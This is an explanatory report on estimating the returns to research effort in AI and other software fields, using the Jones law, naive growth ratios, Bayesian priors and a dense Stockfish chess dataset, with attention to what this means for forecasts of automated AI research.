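# Pooling across software fields and using informative priors to estimate returns to AI software research

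## The returns to research effort and why the AI data are too thin to fix them

The returns to research effort, written r, measure how much a technology improves when more research goes into it. If doubling the research input eventually doubles the technology's efficiency, r is 1; if it eventually produces two doublings, r is 2. Economists have estimated r for computer hardware, crop yields, medical innovation and the productivity of whole countries. People who forecast AI progress want to estimate it for AI software, meaning the training methods, model designs and code that determine how much computing power ("compute") a system needs to reach a given level of performance. AI systems already do part of AI research, and r is a major factor in whether a fully automated research effort would speed up over time or slow down.

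For most kinds of AI software, the only record of past efficiency is one average growth rate covering several years, and an analyst can't estimate r from that rate without extra assumptions. The analyst can supply these in two ways. One is to study AI jointly with other software fields, such as chess engines, on the assumption that the fields are similar. The other is to start from economists' findings about research in the whole economy and adjust them using the AI data. Either way, the estimate depends partly on the AI data and partly on the analyst's choices, and it matters how much each contributes.

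### The Jones law and the threshold at r = 1

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of efficiency, and the left side is its proportional growth rate. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how strongly the current rate of progress responds to current research input. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but with λ = 0.5 they make it only 41% faster, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how fast further progress gets harder as efficiency rises. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence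 Explosions*, calls the duplication of work the "stepping-on-toes" effect and the increasing difficulty the "fishing-out" effect.

The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. To hold the growth rate steady through one doubling of A, the research input has to go through β/λ doublings, which is 1/r. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It also passes 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but its other values do not match.)

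Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of compute c. More efficient software lets the same hardware run proportionally more automated researchers, so the input grows in step with efficiency:

I = cA

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. At r = 1 growth continues at a constant rate, and below 1 it fades.

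Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. Taken literally, the equation implies infinite efficiency soon after that. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. An r above 1 therefore describes a period of accelerating progress of unknown length.

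The derivation also assumes that only thinking drives progress and that the compute needed to test ideas never holds it back. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, states this assumption explicitly. If it is wrong, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) show that if sustained progress needs both researchers and experimental compute, and the compute stays fixed, then adding researchers stops helping and the argument fails whatever the value of λ/β. In a milder version, where extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute, the condition becomes (1 − ε) r > 1, where ε is the percentage gain in effective research input from 1% more compute. Ho and Whitfill put ε near two-thirds, which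 would raise the threshold for r from 1 to about 3.

Evidence on this point is scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace research compute. Their two specifications differ in whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow this way, but whether they must is still an open question. Current estimates of r are far from perfect, and even a perfect one would settle only part of the forecasting question.

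### The naive ratio

The quickest way to estimate r needs only two numbers. Suppose that efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, at constant rates g_A and g_I. The left side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That happens only if the drag from rising difficulty exactly cancels the push from rising input:

β g_A = λ g_I, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

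In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for this problem, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method and recommend it for rough calculations.

Serious forecasts still depend on estimates of the returns to research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 a year) by that of research staff (0.86 a year), both in natural logarithms. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The staff figure comes mainly from headcounts at AI laboratories. The efficiency figure pools four published estimates and is the weaker of the two. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress accelerates by itself, more than all the other inputs together.

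Even with better estimates of the growth rates, the naive ratio would still depend on the assumption of steady growth. When a few researchers enter a new area full of easy gains, for example, efficiency grows faster than r times the growth of research input, and the ratio overstates r while growth slows towards its long-run rate. If growth starts below that rate, the ratio understates r.

The drift can be slow. Under the Jones law, the gap closes at a rate of about λ g_I a year near the long-run path. If input grows 20% a year, closing about 63% of the gap takes five years with λ = 1 and more than twelve with λ = 0.4, which is longer than many AI data series. Consistent with this, Erdil and colleagues prove that with steadily rising input, the naive ratio approaches the right answer as λ becomes large. The ratio can mislead when λ is small, and in computer chess they find it too high by a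 factor of about three.

### How many data points r requires

To see what data would replace the assumption of steady growth, it helps to solve the Jones law. Between two dates t₁ and t₂ it gives

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β θ ∫ I^λ dt

where the integral adds up research input over the interval. If the input series is available, each pair of dated efficiency values supplies one equation. There are three unknowns: λ, β and θ.

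An average growth rate amounts to a single pair, and for any positive λ and β an analyst can find a θ that makes the equation hold for that pair. One growth rate is therefore compatible with every value of r. The naive ratio produces a definite number from it only under the added assumption of steady growth.

Estimating three unknowns takes at least three equations, one for each interval between measurements, and so at least four dated values of A. Progress is also irregular, and a model that allows for this needs at least one more parameter for the size of the random fluctuations. Erdil and colleagues say that this raises the minimum to four data points. They count intervals as data points (67 annual values give them 66), so the minimum with noise is five dated values. Even five would leave no data for checking whether the law fits. Ho and Whitfill concede that they have only an average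 growth rate for AI software quality, and that they assume constant progress because they lack finer data.

More dates would not necessarily help, either. If efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, the data can at best determine the ratio of λ to β, because multiplying both exponents by the same number and adjusting θ leaves the predicted history unchanged. For less extreme cases, Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the effective number of observations for separating the exponents is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of output and input. For US productivity and research input, ρ is 0.974, so 67 annual values carry about as much information on this point as three.

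The ratio of the exponents, r, determines whether automated research accelerates, but the speed depends on their difference, so estimating the ratio alone is not enough. In the example from Chan and colleagues, r is about 1.39 and the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. Scaling the exponents down to λ = 1 and β = 0.72 leaves r unchanged, but the same rise then takes about 23 months. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, it takes about 44 months. All three pairs of exponents would fit a historical record of steady exponential growth equally well.

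The few numbers available may also be inaccurate. Ho and Whitfill use paper counts as a proxy for research input, but they note that their count leaves out computer vision papers, even though language models use techniques from that field. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the apparent return to research may come from the added compute, which would bias r upward.

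The estimate of r also depends on how efficiency is measured. Recording A² in place of A would halve β and so double r. The threshold for r is 1 only if A is proportional to the number of automated researchers that a given stock of compute can support. Reductions in the compute needed to run a model come closest to measuring this, but much of the evidence on AI is about the compute needed to train one.

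### Prior, likelihood and posterior

When the data cannot determine a parameter, an analyst can still use Bayesian statistics to show how much the data narrow it down. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter before seeing the data. The likelihood is how probable the observed data are under each value of the parameter. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the updated distribution.

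In a hypothetical example, r can only be 0.5, 1 or 2. The analyst thinks 1 is the most plausible value, then observes a naive ratio close to 2. Any of the three values could produce this ratio, though with different probabilities, because progress is noisy and the field may be off its long-run path.

| Value of r | Prior | Likelihood of the reading | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
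| 0.5 | 25% | 5% | 0.0125 | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 0.1000 | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 0.1000 | 47% |

The reading is twice as likely if r = 2 as if r = 1, but the prior made r = 1 twice as probable as r = 2, so the posterior gives the two values equal probability. A second analyst who starts with equal probabilities on the three values and sees the same reading ends with 62% on r = 2. If both analysts then see three more independent readings like the first, the first analyst puts 89% on r = 2 and the second 94%, so their disagreement shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5. The choice of prior hardly matters when data are plentiful, but the data on AI software are mostly as thin as in the single-reading case.

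Erdil and colleagues stress that the method works even with fewer data points than parameters, which is why they and Epoch AI use it for fields with only one growth rate. In such cases, however, they cannot test whether the model fits. Erdil and colleagues also warn against a "double update", in which an analyst who has already seen that AI efficiency grows fast shapes the prior to match and so counts that evidence twice. They advise using vague priors unless there are good independent reasons for narrower ones.

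### Two sources of outside information

Other software fields are one place to look for such reasons. Epoch AI already borrows from them informally. It estimates r at about 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish, using a long, dense data series. Its median estimates for four other fields all exceed 1, but the data there are thin. It therefore gives more weight to chess, and says the Stockfish estimate is weak evidence against runaway acceleration if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

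A hierarchical model calculates how much weight to give the other fields' data when estimating r for AI. Each field has its own r, and the model treats these values as draws from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates at the same time. The noisier a field's data, the further its estimate moves towards the common average. The fields might include SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true), linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) and several branches of AI. The analyst has to judge, before seeing the data, whether anything distinguishes AI from the other fields. Someone who thinks AI differs because its experiments need so much compute has a reason not to pool it with the others. With only five or so fields, it is also hard to estimate how much they truly differ, and that quantity controls how far each estimate should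 move.

The prior can instead be based on the economy as a whole. Economists have decades of data on United States productivity and research, from which Epoch AI estimates r at about 0.25. A prior centred there pulls any estimate for AI well below the threshold unless the AI data strongly favour a higher value. How strong that evidence must be depends on how much the analyst thinks AI may differ from the average of all American research. The prior nearly determines the answer if the analyst allows for only a small difference and contributes little if the analyst allows for a large one, and the AI data cannot show which choice is right.

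## Four software fields with one growth figure each

In May 2024 Erdil and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on four software fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. The first two are branches of AI. For each field they used one average growth rate for efficiency, a count of the people publishing research, and a prior they intended to be vague.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Period | Total gain in efficiency | Growth in authors per year |
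|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | about 10,000-fold | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 21-fold | 58% |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | about 1,400-fold | 9% |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 9-fold | 8% |

The doubling times and periods come from the paper. The total gains are calculated from them, and the growth in authors is worked back from the paper's naive ratios.

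### Where the growth figures come from

The computer vision figure concerns image classification, in which a program assigns each photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. They fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The effect of the year represents better algorithms, which let newer models reach the same accuracy with less compute. The compute required halved every 8.95 months on average, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The statistical model assumes a constant pace, and they warn that their data are too poor to show whether the pace was constant.

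Another method gives a slower pace. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which they report as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Such estimates depend heavily on the target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and 0.7 months for a target of 88%.

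In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) records how many frames of play different algorithms needed to reach a fixed median score on 57 Atari video games. The number of frames needed to match the score of DQN, an algorithm from 2015, halved every 11 months. For the scores of three later algorithms, it halved every 10, 15 and 18 months. Progress nearly stopped in 2016, and Dorner found no improvement in 2020 on the best result from 2018.

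Sample efficiency is an odd measure for this purpose because some methods that need fewer frames do more computation on each one, so a gain in sample efficiency may not be a gain in compute efficiency. It also has a hard limit. Dorner notes that if the fitted trend on one simulated walking task continued, a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. The Jones law is meant for quantities that can keep growing exponentially as research input does, and sample efficiency evidently can't for long.

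The SAT figure has the weakest basis. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three solvers from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer and three solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The new solvers on the old computer solved 106, 98 and 77 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 76, 71 and 93. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

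That result compares problem counts and doesn't include a doubling time. Erdil and colleagues derive one by assuming that hardware efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, and that algorithms improved at the same rate. The experiment gives little support for so exact a conversion, because the number of problems solved doesn't rise consistently with speed. Twenty years of hardware progress raised the score of one old solver, Grasp, from 73 to 76, and that of another, siege, from 37 to 93. Fichte and colleagues also caution that the result may not carry over to other problems or solvers.

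Linear programming is used for tasks such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start of the millennium with current ones. They put the average gain from better algorithms at about ninefold for linear programming and about fiftyfold for mixed-integer problems, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Ninefold over twenty years is 3.2 doublings, or one every 6.3 years. Koch and colleagues add that the gains vary greatly between problems and that the averages considerably understate algorithmic progress.

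Later results suggest that a single average can hide a lot of variation. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a linear programming solver for graphics processors that runs three to four times as fast as its predecessor at a loose accuracy setting. At one doubling every 6.3 years, a gain of that size would take ten to thirteen years. The comparison is with one earlier solver of the same type, so it does not measure progress in the whole field. For mixed-integer solvers, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that algorithms and hardware together have produced speed-ups of between a thousandfold and a millionfold since the early 2000s. Koch and colleagues' combined figure is about a thousandfold.

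### Counting authors

Erdil and colleagues measure research input by counting how many different people wrote papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database that labels scholarly papers with the concepts they cover. A computer vision paper must carry both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels. Papers in the other three fields need only one label: "reinforcement learning", "boolean satisfiability problem" or "linear programming".

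These definitions matter as much as the efficiency figures, because halving the growth rate of input doubles the naive ratio. Few people worked on deep learning for vision in 2012, so that count starts low and rises by about 89% a year. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have risen more slowly and given a higher r. In the two solver fields, author counts may miss engineers at software companies who improve commercial products and publish little. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of input measure. They also say they have too little data to compare how well different measures fit, so they have no principled way to choose.

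### The noise model and the priors

Since progress is irregular, Erdil and colleagues add random fluctuations to the Jones law:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the Jones law. In the second, dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. The exponents in the second term are half those in the first because, in the model, extra research acts as if it made time pass faster. If the pace of research quadruples, the expected progress in a month quadruples, but the typical random deviation only doubles, because independent shocks partly cancel.

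In terms of X = A^β, this equation describes a Feller diffusion, a random process whose fluctuations shrink as X approaches zero, which keeps X from going negative. The model is practical here because it has an exact formula for the probability of moving from one value to another over any length of time. The usual approximations work when measurements are close together, but each of these fields has one value of A at the start and one at the end, up to 21 years apart. For linear programming, for example, the likelihood is the probability density of a ninefold gain between 1998 and 2018, given the author counts and particular values of β, λ, θ and σ.

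Erdil and colleagues use independent half-Cauchy priors for β and λ. This distribution covers the positive numbers and has density 2/(π(1 + x²)). Half of its probability lies below 1, and 90% lies between about 0.08 and 12.7. Its upper tail falls off slowly, so very large values keep a non-negligible probability. Because r is the ratio of two such quantities, its prior has a median of 1, meaning even odds that r exceeds 1 before seeing any data, and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5.

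The constant θ needs more care, because its numerical value depends on the units in which A, I and time are expressed. Erdil and colleagues replace it with a quantity that has no units, the starting-rate factor:

θ_s = (initial growth rate of A) / (r g_I)

The denominator is the growth rate that the field would have on its long-run path. A field with θ_s = 1 starts on that path, and a field with θ_s = 3 starts out growing three times as fast. They give θ_s a half-Cauchy prior too, and treat σ in a similar way. (When β is below 1, they shift the prior for θ_s upwards by an amount that depends on σ, to keep efficiency positive.)

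### The estimates

| | Naive ratio | Posterior median of r | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any data | – | 1.00 | 0.027–37.5 | 1,400 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 8.0 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 5.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 12.6 |

All four medians are above 1, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly. The posterior probability that r exceeds 1 is only slightly above 50% for linear programming, about the same as under the prior. It is between 75% and 95% for computer vision and reinforcement learning, whose 25th percentiles are 1.24 and 1.10 but whose 5th percentiles are below 1. It is above 95% for SAT solvers. Epoch AI's article on these results says the finding that the medians exceed 1 is not statistically significant.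 That is hard to reconcile with the SAT interval, which is entirely above 1, though the doubtful doubling time is a separate reason for caution about the SAT result.

These numbers bear on automated AI research less directly than they appear to in the table. Epoch AI points out that the vision data measure training compute and the reinforcement learning data measure the number of samples, so the r = 1 threshold does not quite apply to either. Solver speed is a better match because it measures the computation needed to do a fixed job, but SAT solving and linear programming are not the fields for which forecasters want to know r.

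The posterior also constrains r much more tightly than the two exponents that determine it. In computer vision, β has a median of 0.99 and a 90% interval from 0.22 to 4.05, and λ has a median of 1.41 and an interval from 0.29 to 6.02. Each interval's upper end is about twenty times its lower end, compared with about three times for r. Exponents this uncertain are little help to a forecaster who needs to know the speed of an acceleration as well as its direction.

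### Why one observation narrows r so much

A single growth rate is compatible with every value of r, yet the vision estimate narrows from a 1,400-fold range to a threefold one. The prior on θ_s causes this narrowing, as a simplified version of the model shows. The derivation below was done for this report and does not appear in the paper.

Leave out the noise, and suppose that research input grows exponentially at rate g_I for T years from a starting value I₀. The solution of the Jones law is then

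A(T)^β − A₀^β = βθ I₀^λ (exp(λ g_I T) − 1) / (λ g_I)

where A₀ is the starting efficiency. Dividing both sides by A₀^β, and writing g_A for the average growth rate of efficiency, turns the left side into exp(β g_A T) − 1. On the right, the initial growth rate θ A₀^(−β) I₀^λ now appears multiplied by β/(λ g_I), which is 1/(r g_I). Their product is θ_s by definition. So

exp(β g_A T) − 1 = θ_s (exp(λ g_I T) − 1)

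If θ_s = 1, the two exponentials must be equal, so β g_A = λ g_I and r equals the naive ratio, g_A/g_I, for any value of β. The half-Cauchy prior has its median at θ_s = 1 and puts 59% of its probability between 1/3 and 3. So although this prior looks vague about the starting rate, it favours histories in which the naive ratio is roughly right.

Linear programming gives an idea of how far the starting rate can move the answer. Efficiency grew ninefold, so exp(g_A T) = 9 and g_A T = 2.20. The naive ratio of 1.51 implies g_I T = 1.46. If β = 1, then r equals λ and the equation becomes

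8 = θ_s (exp(1.46 r) − 1)

| θ_s | Growth rate of efficiency, first year | Growth rate, last year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 8% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 1.51 |
| 1/3 | 5% | 15% | 2.21 |

Growth rates are in natural logarithms. All three rows have the same ninefold gain and the same growth in authors. The value of r is below 1 if progress started fast and slowed as the field used up easy gains, and above 2 if progress started slowly and sped up. The average growth rate alone can't distinguish these histories, but even one reliable measurement of solver speed from around 2008 could help an analyst begin to tell them apart.

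The starting rate matters less when β is larger. With β = 0.25, θ_s values of 3, 1 and 1/3 give r of about 0.60, 1.51 and 3.19. With β = 4, they give 1.32, 1.51 and 1.70, because difficulty rises so steeply that a field soon returns to its long-run path wherever it started. A very permissive prior on θ_s would make the estimate of r much less certain. If θ_s could plausibly be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, the same data would allow r to be anything from about 0.005 to 6.2, even with β fixed at 1.

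The length of the record matters as well. When efficiency has grown many times over, the 1s in the equation become negligible and it simplifies to

r ≈ (g_A/g_I) × (1 − ln θ_s / (β g_A T))

The correction for the starting rate is inversely proportional to g_A T, the total log growth in efficiency. With β = 1, moving θ_s from 3 to 1/3 raises r only from 1.28 to 1.62 for computer vision, which had about 13 doublings, but from 0.89 to 2.21 for linear programming, which had about three. The published intervals also widen as the number of doublings falls, from computer vision to SAT solvers (10.5 doublings), reinforcement learning (4.4) and linear programming. Confidence in the vision estimate comes largely from the size of the gain since 2012, and it relies on the assumption that one unchanging law held throughout.

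All four medians are lower than the naive ratios, which is not surprising because the prior for r has a median of 1 and all four ratios are above 1. But the median falls proportionally much further below the ratio for linear programming (1.51 to 1.08) than for reinforcement learning (1.66 to 1.58), although the two fields' total gains are not very different. One possible reason is when the number of authors grew. The naive ratio uses only the average growth rate, whereas the full model adds up research input over the whole period. In the noise-free model with β = 1 and θ_s = 1, linear programming would have an r of 1.10 if the whole increase in authors had come at the start, and 5.5 if it had come at the end. Those extremes are unrealistic, but much milder departures from exponential growth could move the estimate noticeably.

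### The choice of time scale

Erdil and colleagues define θ_s by measuring the initial growth rate against a time scale of 1/(r g_I), the time in which efficiency grows by a factor of e on the long-run path. They chose this time scale because it makes steady exponential growth in both input and efficiency the typical outcome under the prior, a pattern they say they observe in many fields.

Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is "quite significant". They say that with only one data point, if progress is much slower than the chosen scale implies, the model tends to attribute this partly to diminishing returns and so favours small values of r. In the linear programming example, if an analyst picked a time scale a third as long, the prior would be centred on a field that starts at three times its long-run rate (θ_s = 3 in the original units). Fitting the average growth of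 only 11% a year would then require a sharp slowdown in progress, and the central answer (for β = 1, without noise) would fall from 1.51 to 0.89. A time scale three times as long would raise it to 2.21. The choice of scale can therefore put the estimate on either side of 1.

Their choice is reasonable for a mature field, but harder to defend for deep learning in vision in 2012 or Atari-playing programs in 2015, which were both new. Easy early gains would put θ_s above 1 and the true r below the estimate. A slow start, with researchers still building tools and agreeing on benchmarks, would do the opposite. We can't tell from the growth figures which happened.

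### Uncertainty that the intervals leave out

The likelihood treats each field's efficiency gain as known exactly, so the 90% intervals leave out measurement error. This omission is serious in computer vision, where the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. With growth in authors held fixed, those endpoints give naive ratios of 3.7 and 0.51, a wider range than the posterior interval of 0.82 to 2.42, even allowing for the difference between 95% and 90% intervals. Replacing the nine-month doubling time with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lowers the naive ratio from 1.45 to 0.82.

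The reinforcement learning estimate also depends on the target chosen. Dorner's four Atari targets have doubling times of 10 to 18 months, which correspond to naive ratios from 1.83 down to 1.01. The linear programming estimate depends on the choice of problem. With the same author counts, the fiftyfold gain for mixed-integer problems would give a ratio of about 2.7, though not quite the same researchers work on both kinds of problem.

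For SAT solvers, the error in the doubling time would have to be larger to change the conclusion. The naive ratio stays above 1 unless solver efficiency doubles more slowly than once every 8.3 years, about a quarter of the assumed pace. The ratio would also fall to 1 if effective research input had grown by 41% a year, rather than the 9% estimated from the author count. The finding that r is above 1 is therefore more reliable than the value of 3.54, although both depend on a doubling time that nobody measured.

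Erdil and colleagues nonetheless prefer the Bayesian estimates to the bare ratios. They argue that the ratio depends on the same Jones law, so it fails whenever the law fails, and that it has other problems, including that it gives no indication of how uncertain the answer is. They also point to its nearly threefold error in computer chess.

The point about uncertainty is sound, because the posteriors show that computer vision and linear programming are not equally good evidence for an r above 1, which their similar ratios (1.45 and 1.51) don't reveal. The comparison with chess supports less than it seems to, because the chess estimate comes from hundreds of measurements. With only one growth rate, the Bayesian estimate also stays near the naive ratio unless the prior pulls it away, so the method would not reliably have corrected an error of that size.

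## Computer chess, the one software field with a dense series

Of the software fields, computer chess comes closest to having data good enough for a separate check on the one-observation method. Stockfish is a free chess program ("engine") that volunteers keep improving, and its developers track its strength closely. Erdil and colleagues assembled 255 dated values of its efficiency from 2013 onwards, along with a daily record of research input. With that much data, they could fit the Jones law without a prior, using maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values under which the observed history is most probable.

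### From playing strength to efficiency

Stockfish's developers measure strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. The Jones law needs a measure of efficiency instead. A chess engine also plays better when it has more computing time, so any Elo gain from better code is worth some amount of extra compute. Erdil and colleagues assume that a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by

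exp(ΔE / 142.987)

which makes a doubling of efficiency worth 99 points.

The constant appears to come from a rule of thumb on the project's "Useful data" page. According to the copy in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a 1% speed-up adds 1.43 points in longer games and 2.10 in short ones. The page recommends this rule only for speed-ups below about 5%, but Stockfish's efficiency rose several hundredfold over the record, so the conversion applies the rule far outside its recommended range. Using the short-game figure would reduce the logarithm of every efficiency gain, and therefore r, by a third.

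Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, averaged over 30 days. On Fishtest, volunteers' computers play the current engine against a version with one proposed change. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to submit each idea as its own test, so the number of tests is roughly the number of ideas tried. This is arguably a closer measure of research effort than the number of authors.

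The number of tests also depends on hardware. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on neural networks for chess, notes that the project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 candidate improvements a year. A rise in tests can therefore mean more ideas, more donated computing time, or both. The estimate of λ can't show how progress would respond if there were many more researchers but the same amount of compute for experiments.

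### The jump of 2020

Stockfish judged positions with hand-written formulas until August 2020, when it began using a small neural network. The method, called NNUE, recomputes only the parts of the network that a move affects, so it runs fast on ordinary processors. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 points, give or take 2, over 60,000 games. The next official release also included related tuning, and *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts it about 130 points above its predecessor. That gain corresponds to a 2.5-fold rise in efficiency, or about 20 months of progress at Stockfish's average pace.

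Much of the work behind this jump happened outside Stockfish. Programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, developed NNUE first, and the neural-network program AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Fishtest data include none of that research, so in a model with Fishtest as its only input, most of the jump has to be attributed to luck.

Normally distributed noise handles luck of this kind badly. It makes a jump so large almost impossible unless ordinary fluctuations are large as well, and in the Stockfish series they are small. Erdil and colleagues warn that forcing such noise on a series with jumps can bias the exponents. They use a wider family, the stable distributions, and take the version most skewed towards upward jumps. Over a short interval the model is

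(A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β) / β ≈ μ ∫ I^λ dt + noise

where μ (mu) sets the average pace, and the typical size of the noise is

c A^(β − β/α) (∫ I^λ dt)^(1/α)

The constant c sets the overall scale, and lower values of α (alpha) make large jumps more common. At α = 2, the noise is normal and grows with the square root of effort, as in the model for the four sparse fields.

Even with this flexibility, when Erdil and colleagues simulate the fitted model, it rarely produces a jump like the one in 2020. They also caution that the results depend on details of the noise, such as whether research done at the same moment shares the same luck, which they say substantially affects λ, β and r in practice.

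### The estimates and the evidence for them

| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Erdil and colleagues estimated the standard errors by bootstrapping, repeating the fit 100 times to see how much the estimates varied. With these exponents, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28% if testing stays the same. The estimate of r is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1, so it doesn't rule out a value above it.

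The dense series also lets us test whether research input helps to explain progress at all, which is impossible with a single growth rate. If λ were zero, the pace of efficiency improvement would not depend on the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues compared the best fit with λ fixed at zero to the best fit with λ free to vary. The likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of about 0.004, which means that if λ were really zero, an improvement in fit at least this large would arise by chance about once in 250 times. The data are about 60 times as probable under the best fit with λ free as under the best fit with λ at zero.

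That is good evidence, but weaker than the standard error suggests. The estimate of λ is five standard errors above zero, which would normally give a p-value below one in a million. The mismatch is a reason to suspect that the bootstrap understates the uncertainty.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and compared their predictions for the rest. The model with a free λ did better by 2.79 nats, a unit of log-likelihood, meaning it gave the later data about 16 times the probability. This is a slight advantage over some 50 observations. They chose the 80% cut so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. With an earlier cut, the fitted noise was nearly normal in both models, and the comparison depended mainly on which one happened to allow for slightly larger jumps.

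Neither result shows that more testing causes faster progress. Volunteers may run more tests when the engine looks easy to improve. If the arrival of neural networks gave them many promising things to try, for example, tests and progress would rise together even if the number of tests mattered little, and the estimate of λ would be too high. If volunteers instead ran more tests when progress stalled, the estimate would be too low. The usual remedy is to find a variable that changes the amount of testing but doesn't otherwise affect progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none they trusted. They accept that correcting for this problem could overturn their finding that input matters.

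### What two endpoints would have shown

If we had only the average growth rates, we would have to estimate r with the naive ratio. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its tests grew 23% a year, so the ratio is about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted r, which is below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same ratio to measure the returns to AI research. It measures research input more carefully than a head count would, by averaging the growth of researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by their shares of spending. But the ratio also assumes that the field is on a steady path, and a better input measure does not ensure that.

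The starting-rate factor θ_s gives an idea of how far from its long-run path Stockfish began. The following is a rough calculation made here, not a result of Erdil and colleagues. It puts the fitted exponents and the two growth rates into the noise-free relation from the four sparse fields, exp(β g_A T) − 1 = θ_s (exp(λ g_I T) − 1). The record covers ten to eleven years, so take T = 10.5:

exp(0.476 × 0.55 × 10.5) − 1 = 14.6

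exp(0.392 × 0.23 × 10.5) − 1 = 1.58

θ_s = 14.6 / 1.58 ≈ 9.3

So the law, as fitted, has Stockfish starting out about nine times as fast as its long-run rate. The half-Cauchy prior gives a value this high or higher a probability of about 7%. (The upward shift in this prior when β is below 1 only cancels a drag that the noise exerts on A^β, so the plain half-Cauchy is the right comparison here.)

The figure of nine is approximate. Erdil and colleagues don't say whether their growth rates are logarithmic or compounded annually, and the noise-free relation attributes the whole gain, including the jump, to steady research.

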